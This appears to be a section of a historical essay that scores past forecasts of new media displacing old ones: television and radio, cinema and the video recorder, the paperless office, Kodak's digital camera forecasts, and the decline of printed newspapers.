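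Aylesworth did make the forecast, but it was narrower than its title suggests. According to Coy (1949), in *Wayne Coy Analyzes Trends in Broadcasting and Impact of Television*, Aylesworth predicted that "radio as we know it today" would be wiped out within three years. "Powerful network television" would replace it and overshadow "the few weather reports and recorded programs" left to independent stations. He therefore expected the national programmes to end and a few stations to carry on without them.

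Coy told the broadcasters that he and Aylesworth disagreed only about timing, and that three years seemed "much too short". TIME described delegates sitting glumly through the speeches. The association's president, Justin Miller, consoled them by saying that radio was in no immediate danger while television still needed radio's profits.

Coy's figures were more encouraging than the mood in the hall suggested. Radio's revenue had risen by about 12% in 1948 to $408 million, while television took in $8.7 million and lost almost $15 million. More than a quarter of radio stations had lost money, but most of these were new. Of the stations that opened in 1948, 58% made a loss, compared with 15% of those that dated from 1946 or earlier. Even before television was a competitor, new stations had often lost money in their first year, so the losses were largely due to the number of new stations and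 only partly, if at all, to television.

Others in the industry disagreed with Aylesworth. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1949) had already run the headline "TV Won't Kill AM, Stanton Says" (AM was the standard kind of radio). An executive of the New York station WQXR, who thought the experts were wrong, joked in Variety (1949) that if they were right, station owners should play a record of a swan song and lock up the transmitter. In a report also published in Broadcasting (1949), the president of the radio manufacturers' association rejected the idea that radio was doomed and forecast six million television sets in use by 1951. He was right about radio, but there were 13 million television sets by August 1951, more than twice his forecast.

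### What happened to radio

Television did end the big national radio shows, though it took longer than three years. The comedian Jack Benny, a radio star since 1932, had expected radio to keep the listeners who were dissatisfied with television. His show ended in 1955, when its sponsor withdrew. According to Tralfaz (2019), a blog on the history of entertainment, some network programmes lasted into the early 1960s. A contributor to Variety (1949) had come closer than Aylesworth, predicting in January 1949 that television would take radio's audience in three to eight years, a range that includes the year Benny's show ended.

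The number of AM stations instead grew by about a fifth, from almost 1,900 in 1948 to the 2,300 that Fortune's *TV's time of trouble* (1951) reported for August 1951, when Aylesworth's three years had eight months left. Television had only 107 stations then, partly because the FCC had stopped licensing new ones in 1948 while it dealt with technical problems. The freeze may have given network radio some extra time, which Aylesworth could not easily have foreseen.

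| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aylesworth, 1949: national network programmes wiped out | April 1952 | Benny's show ended in 1955 and the last survivors in the early 1960s | About 10 years | Right direction but late |
| Aylesworth, 1949: only a few independent stations left | April 1952 | About 2,300 AM stations in 1951, up from almost 1,900 | 74 years overdue | Wrong direction |
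| Radio manufacturers' president, 1949: six million television sets | 1951 | 13 million by August 1951 | None | Met by its date, but far too low |

Radio survived by becoming cheaper and more local. Stations replaced dramas and comedies with records, which a disc jockey introduced between local news, weather and advertisements. Once families had a television in the living room, they listened to the radio in the kitchen, the bedroom and the car. Small transistor sets, on sale from 1954, let them listen outdoors as well, where they could not watch television. Few radio station owners could have afforded to switch to television. At the 1949 convention, an official of the broadcasters' association said an average television station cost up to $350,000 to build and equip and $221,000 a year to run.

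Aylesworth had therefore described the new programming fairly well, but he was wrong to think that recorded programmes and weather reports could support only a handful of stations. His forecast was about the programmes NBC had made while he ran it, which he treated as the whole of radio.

The companies behind network radio did better than the programmes. In *The New-Media Crisis of 1949*, Jerz quotes Terry Teachout of the Wall Street Journal, who points out that CBS and NBC used their radio income to cover television's early losses and were still the leading broadcasters in the 1960s. Benny and Bob Hope moved to television and flourished, but many other radio stars did not. Teachout writes that listeners "switched off their radios without a second thought".

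### Television and the cinema

Film people were making forecasts about television before most Americans had seen it. In 1936 the writer J. C. Furnas hoped to watch national events live on a cinema screen and, some time later, to get "my inaugurals, prize fights and football games at home". He guessed well about home television, but cinemas never regularly showed live news. Dyson Carter wrote in a Canadian newspaper in August 1945 that tests had shown people would not watch films at home nearly as often as they listened to the radio. Mental Floss reprints this in a list of bad forecasts.

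By 1951 pessimists expected films to follow vaudeville "into limbo", as Fortune put it. Fortune thought this unlikely in the near future, but warned that a disaster like it would happen within the decade unless Hollywood adapted. Jack Warner of Warner Bros. was more confident in a speech that Film Bulletin (1952) reported. He said that television had begun to "level off", that cinema's competitors "make inroads for a short spell", and that nothing could replace a fine motion picture.

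Warner was badly wrong about the cinemas. In 1948, more than two-thirds of Americans went to the pictures every week, according to Edward Jay Epstein's 2005 Los Angeles Times article *Forget the Movies, TV Is King in Hollywood*. With a population of about 147 million, that would be almost 100 million people, which may be a little high but is not far from the 90 million usually given for 1930. From 1969, cinemas sold about one billion tickets a year, according to *The Industry at the Dawn of the Decade*, a history of Hollywood in the 1980s. That is 19 million a week, so cinemas had lost about four-fifths of their weekly audience in two decades.

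Television was probably the main cause. America's Future's *The old media are the new media* describes a survey of 400 television owners in Washington, D.C., at the end of 1949. Adults in these households went to the cinema 72% less than before, and their radio listening had also fallen sharply from 3 hours and 42 minutes a day. A large set then cost $695, half the price of a new car, so these early buyers may have been unusually keen. But cinema-going fell by about as much nationally over the next twenty years, as almost every household bought a set. Americans also went to the cinema less because they were spending more of their free time on travel and on their homes, and the 1.3 million sets in use in 1949 could not have emptied many cinemas by themselves.

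The pessimists were also wrong, since cinemas did not die out as vaudeville had, and selling a billion tickets a year is still a large business. The studios could also survive by selling films to television. Television Digest (1949) advised them to do so and reminded them that newspapers had first scorned radio, then fought it, then joined it. It also noted that the government was forcing the studios to sell their cinemas, which would leave the cinema owners with most of the problem.

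An experiment in Chicago gave an early sign of how this would turn out. From January to March 1951, the manufacturer Zenith broadcast ninety scrambled films to 300 families, who could unscramble one for a dollar by telephoning the operator. Most of the films were at least two years old. The average family still watched 1.7 a week, more than three times the national rate of cinema-going, and families paid 99% of the bills, although Zenith could only cut off those who didn't. Fortune acknowledged that some of this was due to novelty, but the experiment was still much better evidence about watching films at home than Carter's unnamed tests.

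As audiences left cinemas, the studios came to earn most of their revenue elsewhere. Epstein, using figures the studios supplied privately to their trade association, found that cinemas provided all of their revenue in 1948 and less than 20% in 2003. A reader's summary of Epstein's book, *The Big Picture*, gives the major studios' worldwide income from cinemas as $6.9 billion in 1948, in 2003 dollars, and $7.48 billion in 2003. If those figures are right, cinemas lost most of their American audience while the studios' income from them hardly changed.

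### Did Zanuck say it?

The most famous forecast about television and film is attributed to Darryl Zanuck, head of the studio 20th Century Fox. In 1946, he reportedly said that television would not hold any market for more than six months because "People will soon get tired of staring at a plywood box every night."

No interview, speech or newspaper report from the time is known to contain Zanuck's remark. Mental Floss and Scientific American both quote it and give the year, but not where or to whom he said it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a different version, in which television "won't last". Terra Media's *Quotes Z*, a reference list, marks the quotation "1946, source unknown". Zanuck may have said something of the kind, but the remark should not count in any score of past forecasts.

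Zanuck did make forecasts in writing. In a signed letter to Harrison's Reports, a trade paper for cinema owners, he predicted the "destruction of the exhibitors" if they did not give the studios a larger share of the profits. He asked the editor to print the letter or keep it on file because he wanted to "go on record". Warner's 1952 speech is a better example of a studio head playing down television.

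### Valenti and the video recorder

Thirty years after Warner's speech, the studios feared the video recorder, which let viewers tape films from television broadcasts and keep them. On 12 April 1982, Jack Valenti, president of the studios' trade association, testified before a House subcommittee in favour of a bill to put a charge on recorders and blank tapes and pass the money to copyright owners. Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reprints much of his testimony, including his claim that the recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone".

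Valenti's testimony is famous for the strangler comparison, but it also included a forecast that can be checked. Films earned money in cinemas and then from cable, network television, prerecorded cassettes and other markets. He argued that home taping would make these later markets unprofitable, and that the industry would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage" unless Congress protected it. Congress never passed the proposed charge. Universal and Disney had also sued Sony, which made the Betamax recorder, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in January 1984, so the studios faced home taping without the protection Valenti had said they needed.

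His main calculation came from a survey of 250 households with recorders. They had taped 93 films in three days, and he assumed they kept 56 of them. At that rate, the 2.4 million American homes with recorders would keep about 65 million films a year, worth $3.2 billion at $50 per cassette. (The published testimony gives the figure as 6.5 million, but that matches neither the survey nor the $3.2 billion.) The arithmetic is sound, but the price is a weak assumption, because few of these families would have paid $50 for each film they taped for free.

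What happened instead is clear from the studios' revenue, which *The Brave New Ancillary World*, another history of 1980s Hollywood, breaks down by source:

| Source of studio revenue | 1980, $ million | 1990, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| American cinemas | 1,183 | 2,100 |
| Foreign cinemas | 911 | 1,200 |
| Home video | 280 | 5,100 |
| Pay cable | 240 | 1,100 |
| Network television | 430 | 100 |
| All sources, including others | 3,994 | 13,200 |

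Home video went from 7% of revenue to almost 39%. Prerecorded cassettes, one of the markets that Valenti expected the recorder to ruin, became the largest of all. By 1988, rental made up more than 80% of the US video business. Cinemas also suffered little, with ticket sales staying at around a billion a year. Valenti was right about the network television market, where payments for films fell by more than three-quarters, although this was mainly because viewers had already seen the films on cassette or cable. For the industry as a whole, his forecast is graded "wrong direction".

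Valenti overestimated the damage video recorders would do, but he also underestimated how many homes would have one. He cited a Japanese estimate that 30 to 35 million American homes would have a recorder by 1990, and told Congress that two-thirds of households would not. By 1989 more than 62 million homes had one, almost 70% of homes with a television. If each recorder had cost the studios money, as Valenti claimed, the higher number would have increased their losses.

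He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was asking Congress for money, as Sousa had been in 1906. But the studios' fear seems to have been genuine, because Universal and Disney spent eight years on their lawsuit. The studios had hoped to get rich from pay-per-view, which let them charge for every showing and gave viewers nothing to keep. Frank Rothman, chairman of the studio MGM/UA, predicted that once 20 million homes could receive it, *Rocky III* would earn $50 million in a single night, at $5 a home with the proceeds split. That would have required every one of those homes to buy the film on the same evening. Pay-per-view never became nearly as big a business as home video.

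## Office paper and photographic film: forecasts made inside Xerox and Kodak

Unlike the film studios, which were forecasting the effects of a machine that other companies had built, Xerox and Kodak were inventing replacements for their own main products. Xerox made its money from paper copies, but by 1975 its researchers were planning offices in which people would read from screens. That same year, an engineer at Kodak, which depended on film sales, built a camera that needed no film. Forecasters at both companies got the direction of change right, but office paper use kept rising for another quarter of a century, and demand for film lasted about as long before it collapsed.

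### The paperless office of 1975

The usual source for the prediction of a paperless office is BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975), which collected the opinions of more than a dozen people who sold or studied office equipment. The boldest forecast came from Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, who expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980 and said that "by 1990, most record-handling will be electronic." Later writers, including The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?*, often credit the 1990 forecast to the magazine.

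George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that in 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents and get his mail. About paper he said only, "I don't know how much hard copy I'll want in this world." Although he didn't predict the end of paper, he is now more famous than Giuliano for doing so. The Conversation describes his view as a belief that the paperless office was inevitable. *The Office of the Future* (Walters, 2008), a blog post, reprints his exact words but summarises them as a prediction that people would need less paper.

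Pake's boss, Jack Goldman, made a firmer forecast. He did not know whether disks or microfilm would replace the filing cabinet, but he said "we do know that storage will be other than paper." His forecast was about filing and did not address how much people would print in order to read.

*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that Xerox leased its copiers, charged by the copy, and had 82% of the world market for plain-paper copying in 1975. Pake's forecast of a revolution threatened that business, but Xerox also hoped to sell the electronic office, so the fact that he worked there does little to make his forecast more credible. Evelyn Berezin, whose company made text-editing typewriters, disagreed with the enthusiasts. She said that changing people's habits "always takes longer than we expect", and recalled that the computer industry had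 once thought the whole world would convert by 1960. She was right, though she also had an interest, since her machines typed on paper.

Other forecasters soon predicted that offices would move away from paper on a similar schedule. Herschler and Slany, in *The "Paperless Office"*, cite a US General Accounting Office prediction that paperless offices would be commonplace in federal agencies by 1990. Lecht (1981) described a series of imagined offices, with less paper in the 1990s and "virtually no paper" in the 21st century. He was wrong about the 1990s, but the deadline for his second prediction could be as late as 2100.

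### Why computers first increased the use of paper

American consumption of writing and printing paper more than tripled between 1959 and 1986, from 6.83 million to 21.99 million tons, growing somewhat faster than the economy. Tenner (1988), in *The Paradoxical Proliferation of Paper*, gives these figures and cites an estimate that the annual page count of American businesses rose about 65% between 1981 and 1984, from 850 billion to 1.4 trillion, when personal computers were first reaching offices.

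Forecasters had already badly underestimated the demand for paper in the case of the copier. When Xerox introduced its 914 model in 1959, a leading consulting firm thought the whole country would need no more than 5,000, but Xerox went on to lease more than 200,000. A typist using carbon paper could make seven or eight copies at most, so few people expected to receive one. Once copying was easy, many more did. Tenner recalls a college that sent the paperwork for his office key to six administrators.

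Computers had a similar effect. Tenner's main point is that the forecasters expected a fixed quantity of information to move from paper to disk, but the quantity was growing rapidly. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 documents a year and prints them all. If computers let it produce 100,000 and it prints only 5%, it has become 95% paperless but prints five times as many documents. Paul Saffo, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future, made the same argument in 1989, comparing the information industry to a piñata with a thin paper crust around a much larger electronic core.

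This explains why people had more to print, but not why they printed it. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper, two British researchers, studied workplaces to find out, and published the results in 2002 as *The Myth of the Paperless Office*. American Heritage's review of the book describes their findings. They found that people often read from several documents at once, which is easy on a desk and awkward on a screen. People also skim, turn back and write in the margins. In a meeting, everyone can see whether a colleague is studying a paper report or has pushed it aside, whereas someone behind a laptop may be reading email. Sellen and Harper call the things that paper makes easy to do its "affordances".

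Sellen and Harper's best example is air-traffic control. Controllers kept a paper strip for each flight in a rack beside the radar screen, which critics considered backward. Sellen and Harper found that a controller could tilt a strip to mark a problem, reorder the strips as planes changed position, and write on one while talking to a pilot. Colleagues could see at a glance how busy the controller was. In another case, a police force gave its officers laptops for interviewing victims of crime. The officers found themselves attending to the computer instead of the victim, and most went back to taking notes on paper and typing them up later.

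Computers also changed where documents were printed. Offices had once printed a document, copied it and sent the copies round. Now they sent the file, and each recipient looked at it and decided whether to print it. *Is Paperless Really More?*, an article from around the end of the 1990s, found that printers' share of paper use was growing while photocopiers' share was shrinking. It predicted that paper and electronic documents would coexist for a long time.

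### The later fall in paper use

In the early and middle 1990s, American paper sales rose by 6% or 7% a year. Use of printing and writing paper as a whole peaked around 2000, though sales of plain office paper were still growing in 2005, at less than 4% a year. By then each office worker was already using less, according to John Maine, a paper-industry economist quoted by The Christian Science Monitor. Total use has since fallen too, so the decline that Giuliano expected by 1980 came more than twenty years late.

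The date when most record-handling became electronic is less clear. A 1997 survey by Wang Laboratories found about 94% of business information still on paper, but Wang sold office computer systems and stood to benefit from a high figure. Tenner had written nine years earlier that much less information was on paper than ever before. The two were probably counting different things. By about 2005, companies had moved much of their storage onto networks and filing was disappearing from secretaries' job descriptions, which suggests that Giuliano's threshold was crossed between those dates.

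Sellen and Harper's book makes a more modest claim than its title suggests. They expected new technologies to "shift the role of paper rather than replace it", so that people would print while preparing work, then throw the paper away and keep the electronic version. They were right about storage. But if people print because paper is better for reading, annotating and passing round, printing should not have fallen while they still did those things. Maine instead thought people were becoming comfortable with documents that existed only in electronic form, and another analyst noted that 47% of the workforce had started work after computers reached the office. Habit therefore seems to explain part of what Sellen and Harper attributed to the properties of paper. Maine also blamed weak hiring of office workers, which can explain slower total sales but not lower use per worker.

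Completely paperless offices are still rare. An article in The Conversation, published after tablets had become common, cites a report that only 1% of European businesses had achieved one. The article also says that the average company's paper use was growing by 25% a year, which is not believable, because at that rate it would grow ninefold in ten years. Most offices still use some paper, but people who took the title *The Myth of the Paperless Office* to mean that offices would always need as much paper as they did in 2002 were wrong.

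| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giuliano, 1975: business use of paper declining | 1980 | Use rose until about 2000 or later | More than 20 years | Right direction but late |
| Giuliano, 1975: most record-handling electronic | 1990 | Probably between 1997 and 2005 | 7 to 15 years | Right direction but late |
| Pake, 1975: a screen and keyboard on his desk | 1995 | Common in offices by then | None | Met by its date |
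| Tenner, 1988: electronics to keep driving up paper use for a decade | 1998 | Sales grew 6% to 7% a year in the early and middle 1990s | None | Met by its date |
| Sellen and Harper, 2002: paper changes its role but remains | No date | Offices store little on paper and use less of it | Not scored | Right direction |

### What Kodak knew about film

Kodak had more to lose than Xerox. At its height, it controlled almost 70% of the American film market and earned gross margins of close to 70% on film, according to the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*. Its founder, George Eastman, had sold cameras cheaply so that people would buy film for them, and estimated that each camera would use at least twenty rolls.

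Steve Sasson finished Kodak's first digital camera in 1975. It recorded 10,000 pixels, and managers doubted that anyone would want to look at photographs on a television. When Sasson's supervisor asked whether the work should continue, the head of the division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." In his 1976 technical report, Sasson described a possible later version as a small device that could take colour pictures in very low light, store them in removable solid-state memory and send them over ordinary communication lines. He gave no date, but his description fits the cameras people bought 25 years later well.

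The exchange comes from *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), an earlier draft of Vinokurova and Kapoor's study. According to the same draft, Kodak managers forecast as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s.

Three years after that forecast, on 24 August 1981, Sony alarmed the industry by demonstrating the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored 50 pictures on a small magnetic disk. Larish, in *Electronic Imaging In Consumer Photography*, recalls that many people then predicted the end of film. One of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should be worried. With the chief executive's support, Barabba began a large study of how quickly digital photography might replace film.

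*How Kodak Failed*, an article by one of Barabba's later colleagues, gives the best-known account of the study. Barabba's team looked at the cost of digital equipment, the quality of its pictures and prints, and whether cameras, displays and printers from different makers would work together. All three suggested that few people would switch at first. The team also identified milestones that would make digital photography viable without film, including a million-pixel camera. They concluded that digital photography could replace Kodak's film business, but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare.

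The reasoning was sound, because in the 1980s 80% of film cameras in use cost less than $50 and took pictures as sharp as those from a digital camera with more than two million pixels. Sony's prototype had 279,300 pixels and the company expected to charge about $660 for it, so a household would have paid at least thirteen times the price of most film cameras for a far worse picture.

### How good was the ten-year forecast?

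The colleague calls the study's conclusions "remarkably accurate", but the article appeared about thirty years after the study and promotes Barabba's book. It is also unreliable on at least one point. According to the article, Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988 and later sold it in pieces for about half the price, but Vinokurova and Kapoor list three sales in 1994 that add up to almost $6.2 billion.

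Kodak's forecast of "ten years to prepare" can be read in two ways. If it meant that film was safe until about 1991, it was right, and even too cautious. Kodak's 1991 digital camera for professionals cost at least $20,000, and the company sold 974 of that series in four years. As a prediction that digital cameras would replace film in about 1991, the forecast was more than a decade too early. Worldwide sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999, film sales began to fall only in 2001, and digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. The million-pixel milestone was misleading too, because a technology that works in a laboratory can still be far too expensive for a family. Kodak built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels in 1986, sixteen years before digital cameras outsold film cameras.

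The less famous forecast from 1978 was better. It looked more than twenty years ahead and got the decade right.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak managers, 1978: digital replaces film in the 2000s | 2009 at the latest | Digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002 | None | Met by its date |
| Barabba, 1981: film safe for about ten years | About 1991 | Film sales began to fall in 2001 | None | Met by its date |
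| Barabba, 1981: digital replaces film after about ten years | About 1991 | Digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002 | About 11 years | Right direction but late |

Camera sales are an imperfect threshold for displacement, because people who owned film cameras could keep buying film. In this case, though, film use soon declined too, and Kodak stopped making Kodachrome, its famous colour film, in 2009. Film has since had a small revival among enthusiasts but has not returned to common use.

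### Why a good forecast did not save Kodak

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. According to Barabba's colleague, its managers ignored an accurate warning and wasted the ten years they had by using digital technology to support the film business. The clearest example is the Advantix Preview camera of 1996, which cost more than $500 million to develop and launch. Its digital display let people check their shots, but they still had to buy film and prints. *Festschrift*, a study of Kodak's research laboratories, also blames conservative managers who kept relying on an outdated technology.

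Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, rejects the idea that managers failed to see digital photography coming. Shih had run Kodak's consumer digital business, so this is partly a defence of his own record. Vinokurova and Kapoor also relied on interviews with former managers, but checked them against company reports and archives. One analyst estimated in 1992 that Kodak was losing between $200 million and $400 million a year on electronic photography, which supports their case that the company did not ignore the warning.

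Kodak knew that film would disappear in the 2000s but found it harder to predict when digital photography would be profitable. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, said later, "We thought that digital would come fast". He expected the digital business to break even in 1997. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) reports that it lost $440 million that year and broke even only in 2003. Four years later, Apple introduced the iPhone, and smartphones then began to replace digital cameras as well.

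Kodak also could not tell from the forecast who would make money from digital photography. The company had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, but so many firms had entered the business that nobody earned margins like those on film. In 1997 Gary DiCamillo, the head of Polaroid, had expected revenue from digital photography but was "not sure about profit", because customers would have nothing to keep buying after the camera.

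Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller rival, survived, which suggests that Kodak's decline was not inevitable. Both firms spent a similar share of their sales on research, and both tried to move into pharmaceuticals. Kodak borrowed heavily to buy Sterling, then sold it six years later, partly because Kodak could not afford to develop three large businesses at once. Kodak had enough warning to diversify, and it chose when and how to do so.

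### More documents, more paper; more photographs, no film

Someone still had to read the documents that word processors produced, and for years paper was the most convenient way to read them, so each new computer led to more printing. Digital cameras, by contrast, recorded the image without film. People took far more photographs than before, but the additional ones needed no film.

Cinema was a partial exception. In 1992 Kodak introduced Cineon, a system that scanned cinema film into a computer for editing and recorded the result back onto film. Directors could edit digitally and keep their film cameras, so the computer helped prolong the use of film, as it had with paper in the office. But cinema film was only 10% to 15% of Kodak's film production, too little to make up for the loss of family snapshots.

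In its last big plan, Kodak assumed that home photographers would behave like office workers and print more if they took more pictures. Ink also had profit margins almost as good as those on film. In 2005 the company appointed Antonio Perez, who had been an executive at the printer maker Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive. It launched its own home printers in 2007, just as the iPhone went on sale. Phones soon had screens good enough for looking at photographs and an easy way to send them, so most people had no reason to print.

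## Printed newspapers and the internet

Phones and computers let people read the news without a printed newspaper. American newspapers had survived radio and television, but since 2005 they have lost about two-thirds of their print circulation and three-quarters of their jobs. Four people are well known for forecasting the end of newspapers: the broadcaster Ted Turner in 1981, the journalism professor Philip Meyer in 2004, the futurist Ross Dawson in 2010 and Jeffrey Cole, who directs a research centre at the University of Southern California, in 2012. Publishers were still printing newspapers after every deadline that has passed. But people who expected newspapers to stay healthy were also wrong, because the losses were so heavy.

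### Turner's ten years

In 1981, Turner, who had recently launched the cable channel CNN, told a meeting of newspaper publishers that they were "becoming very rapidly technologically obsolete". He said that newspapers "as we know them today" would be gone within ten years, or at least "serving a very reduced role". Miller, the managing editor of a West Virginia newspaper, quoted the speech in a column 33 years later. Printing Impressions' *PI's 45th ANNIVERSARY* describes an interview from the same period in which Turner gave his reasons, which were that distributing paper was inefficient and expensive and that new technologies would compete with it.

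Weekday newspaper circulation fell only about 1% between 1981 and 1991, from 61.4 million to 60.7 million, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). Sunday circulation rose from 55.2 million to 62.1 million over the same decade.

Turner's forecast that newspapers would be gone was wrong, and its deadline passed 35 years ago. He set no threshold for "a very reduced role", but half the 1981 circulation is a reasonable one. Weekday circulation fell below that level in 2018. Pew's count includes digital copies, so print circulation must have fallen below it somewhat earlier. By that measure, Turner was right about the direction but up to 27 years too early.

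In December 1993, two years after his deadline, Turner told a cable industry convention that "it's over" for newspapers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CABLE POWER* (1993). Weekday circulation that year was 59.8 million. The steep losses came with the internet, which was not the rival Turner had in mind. The internet also competed with cable news, and Miller noted with some satisfaction that CNN's own audience had sunk to a 20-year low.

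### The straight line to 2043

Meyer's date of 2043 is the most famous, but he never offered it as a forecast. *The Vanishing Newspaper* mainly argued that accurate papers win trust and that trust brings profits, so owners should accept lower margins and spend more on reporting. In 2005, Crayton reviewed the book for a magazine at the University of North Carolina, where Meyer taught. She wrote the review as a letter to regional newspapers, warning that if they kept losing readers at the current rate, the last daily readers would drop their subscriptions in April 2043.

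The 2043 date comes from extending a straight-line trend in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share who said they read a newspaper every day had been falling by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach zero in 2043, which implies roughly 39% in 2004, 26% in 2017 and 18% in 2025.

Crayton had kept the "if", but others left it out. In *The Elite Newspaper of the Future*, Meyer (2008) complained that The Economist had reported his calculation as the moment when newsprint dies in America and "the last exhausted reader tosses aside the last crumpled edition". Meyer agreed that the line reached zero in April 2043 (The Economist had put it in the first quarter), but he objected that no publisher would keep printing until one reader was left. "The industry would lose critical mass and collapse long before then," he wrote. People have therefore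 been quoting 2043 as Meyer's date for the end of newspapers, although he expected it much sooner.

Newspaper reading has declined faster than Meyer's line predicted. The line gives 26% of Americans reading a paper every day in 2017, but a Reuters Institute survey that year found that only 22% read one at least once a week. *Decline of News-on-paper* (Dawson, 2017) reproduces the result. The institute surveys people online, so it probably misses some older readers who still take a paper, but daily readers are only a fraction of weekly readers. In a 2025 poll in the Chicago area, 5% said they got news from a printed newspaper "all the time", compared with 18% on the line. Neither survey asked Meyer's question, and the Chicago result may not hold nationally.

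The projected line falls from 39% in 2004 to 21% in 2022, a drop of a little under half. Weekday circulation, a separate check, fell by 62% over those years, from 54.6 million to 20.9 million, even though the count includes digital copies and the population grew. The calculation that became a byword for the death of newspapers has so far underestimated their decline.

Meyer's actual forecast, of a collapse well before 2043, is not yet due. The supply of paper already shows one sign of lost critical mass. By April 2026 the United States had only one newsprint producer left, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and newsprint prices had risen by nearly 18% in a year. Mills lose customers as papers close, and the remaining papers pay more when a mill stops making newsprint.

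Meyer also suggested that a smaller paper, published less often and full of analysis for well-educated readers, might survive. This was advice, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast, but publishers have followed the part about printing less often.

### Dawson's extinction timeline

In October 2010 Dawson published *Newspaper extinction timeline*, a chart predicting when newspapers would end in about fifty countries and regions. The United States came first, in 2017, followed by the United Kingdom and Iceland in 2019, Canada and Norway in 2020, and Australia and Hong Kong in 2022. The chart predicted 2030 for Germany and 2039 for Argentina. Dawson based the dates on factors such as the price of phones and tablets, the age of the population and government support for the press.

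The word "extinction" in the title was misleading. The dates marked when newspapers "in their current form" would become "insignificant", and Dawson's notes said that news on paper would continue in various forms after that. The chart did not quantify "insignificant", but seven years later, in his *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline* (2017), Dawson defined it as less than 2.5% of total advertising revenue.

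By that measure he was wrong about 2017, as he admitted. American newspapers earned $18 billion from advertising in 2016, about 70% of it, or roughly $12.6 billion, from print. For that to be 2.5% of the advertising market, the market would have had to be $504 billion, more than twice what American advertisers were spending.

But he may have conceded too much. Pew Research Center (2022) estimated newspapers' advertising revenue for 2020 at $9.6 billion. If 70% of that still came from print, which is probably too high, print earned $6.7 billion. That is 2.5% of an advertising market of about $270 billion, and the American market grew past that size in the early 2020s. Print newspapers therefore probably did become "insignificant" in Dawson's sense, four or five years after his date. Few people would have guessed this from the chart's title, because newspapers were still printing tens of millions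 of copies.

Eighteen of the places on the chart had dates that passed by the end of 2025, and most of those forecasts are hard to score. *Is this the end of newspapers?* (de Lisle, 2023) reports that its author was still taking two papers a day in Britain four years after the deadline there. This shows that printed papers had not died out, but Dawson did not predict that they would, and it does not show how much advertising those papers carried. Sales have fallen fast. Snoddy's *Reports of printed newspapers' death are greatly exaggerated… for now* quotes Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, as saying that most national papers were losing between 7% and 10% of their sales each year. After ten years at that rate, they would have between 35% and 48% of their original sales.

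Dawson wrote in 2017 that his other early dates, including those for Britain, Canada and Norway, would "fairly safely" turn out wrong. He was more hopeful about the dates for the next group, which included Finland, Singapore and Australia. *Newspapers are still on the extinction timeline*, from the Australian trade site Mumbrella, reports a newer forecast by the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch that newspapers have 15 years left.

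By 2017, Dawson expected newspapers in many developing countries to fade sooner than he had forecast. In 2010, he had given Chinese cities until 2031 and put India in a group for 2040 or later, because growth in both countries had seemed certain to continue. Chinese newspaper advertising had since reportedly dropped 40% in one year as people turned to their phones. If he is right, the chart overpredicted decline in the first few rich countries and underpredicted it in much of the rest of the world, though none of the later dates has arrived.

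He also said that he did not believe in predictions and had made these to shake complacent executives into action. His firm sold strategy workshops to media companies and listed the workshops on the chart, so he also had a commercial reason to be provocative. But he heard that managers at one South African company had used the chart to justify doing nothing, because their date was 2037.

### Cole's five years

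In *Five years later*, a column from March 2018, Cole restates his forecast that almost all printed newspapers in the United States would disappear within five years. He expected three or four national papers (The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and perhaps USA Today) to keep printing somewhat longer, and more than four newspapers to survive in the long term as digital publications. He dates the forecast to 2012 in some places and 2013 in others, so the five years ended in 2017 or 2018.

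Like Meyer, Cole expected print to end long before the last reader gave it up, because delivering each copy costs more as subscribers leave. If, for example, sending a van round a neighbourhood costs $60 a morning, each paper costs $2 to deliver with 30 subscribers but $10 with six. Cole thought that once a block in Long Island or Beverly Hills was down to between five and ten readers, the expense would lead even The New York Times or the Los Angeles Times to stop printing.

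One editor offered to bet Cole $50,000 that the forecast was wrong. Cole refused, saying that as a lover of newspapers he would hope to lose. In the 2018 column he was glad he had not taken the bet and wrote, "No excuses, we were wrong." He still maintained that only the timing was wrong, but he was also wrong about the extent, since about 5,400 newspapers are still in print nearly nine years after the forecast's first possible deadline. He was right that the big national papers would keep printing and that some papers would survive without print, as the New Jersey Star-Ledger and the Birmingham News in Alabama have done.

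The one development Cole said he had not foreseen was billionaires buying newspapers. Jeff Bezos had bought The Washington Post, and the wealthiest man in Southern California had just bought the Los Angeles Times. Foundations controlled The Guardian and the Tampa Bay Times. This explains why a few famous papers survived, but more than 6,000 others remained, most of them small weeklies unlikely to attract such a buyer. Rich owners have not stopped readers from leaving, either. Brooker (2026), in *US newspaper circulations 2025*, found that print circulation at 25 of the largest American papers fell by 12.5% in a year, and at The Washington Post by 21%.

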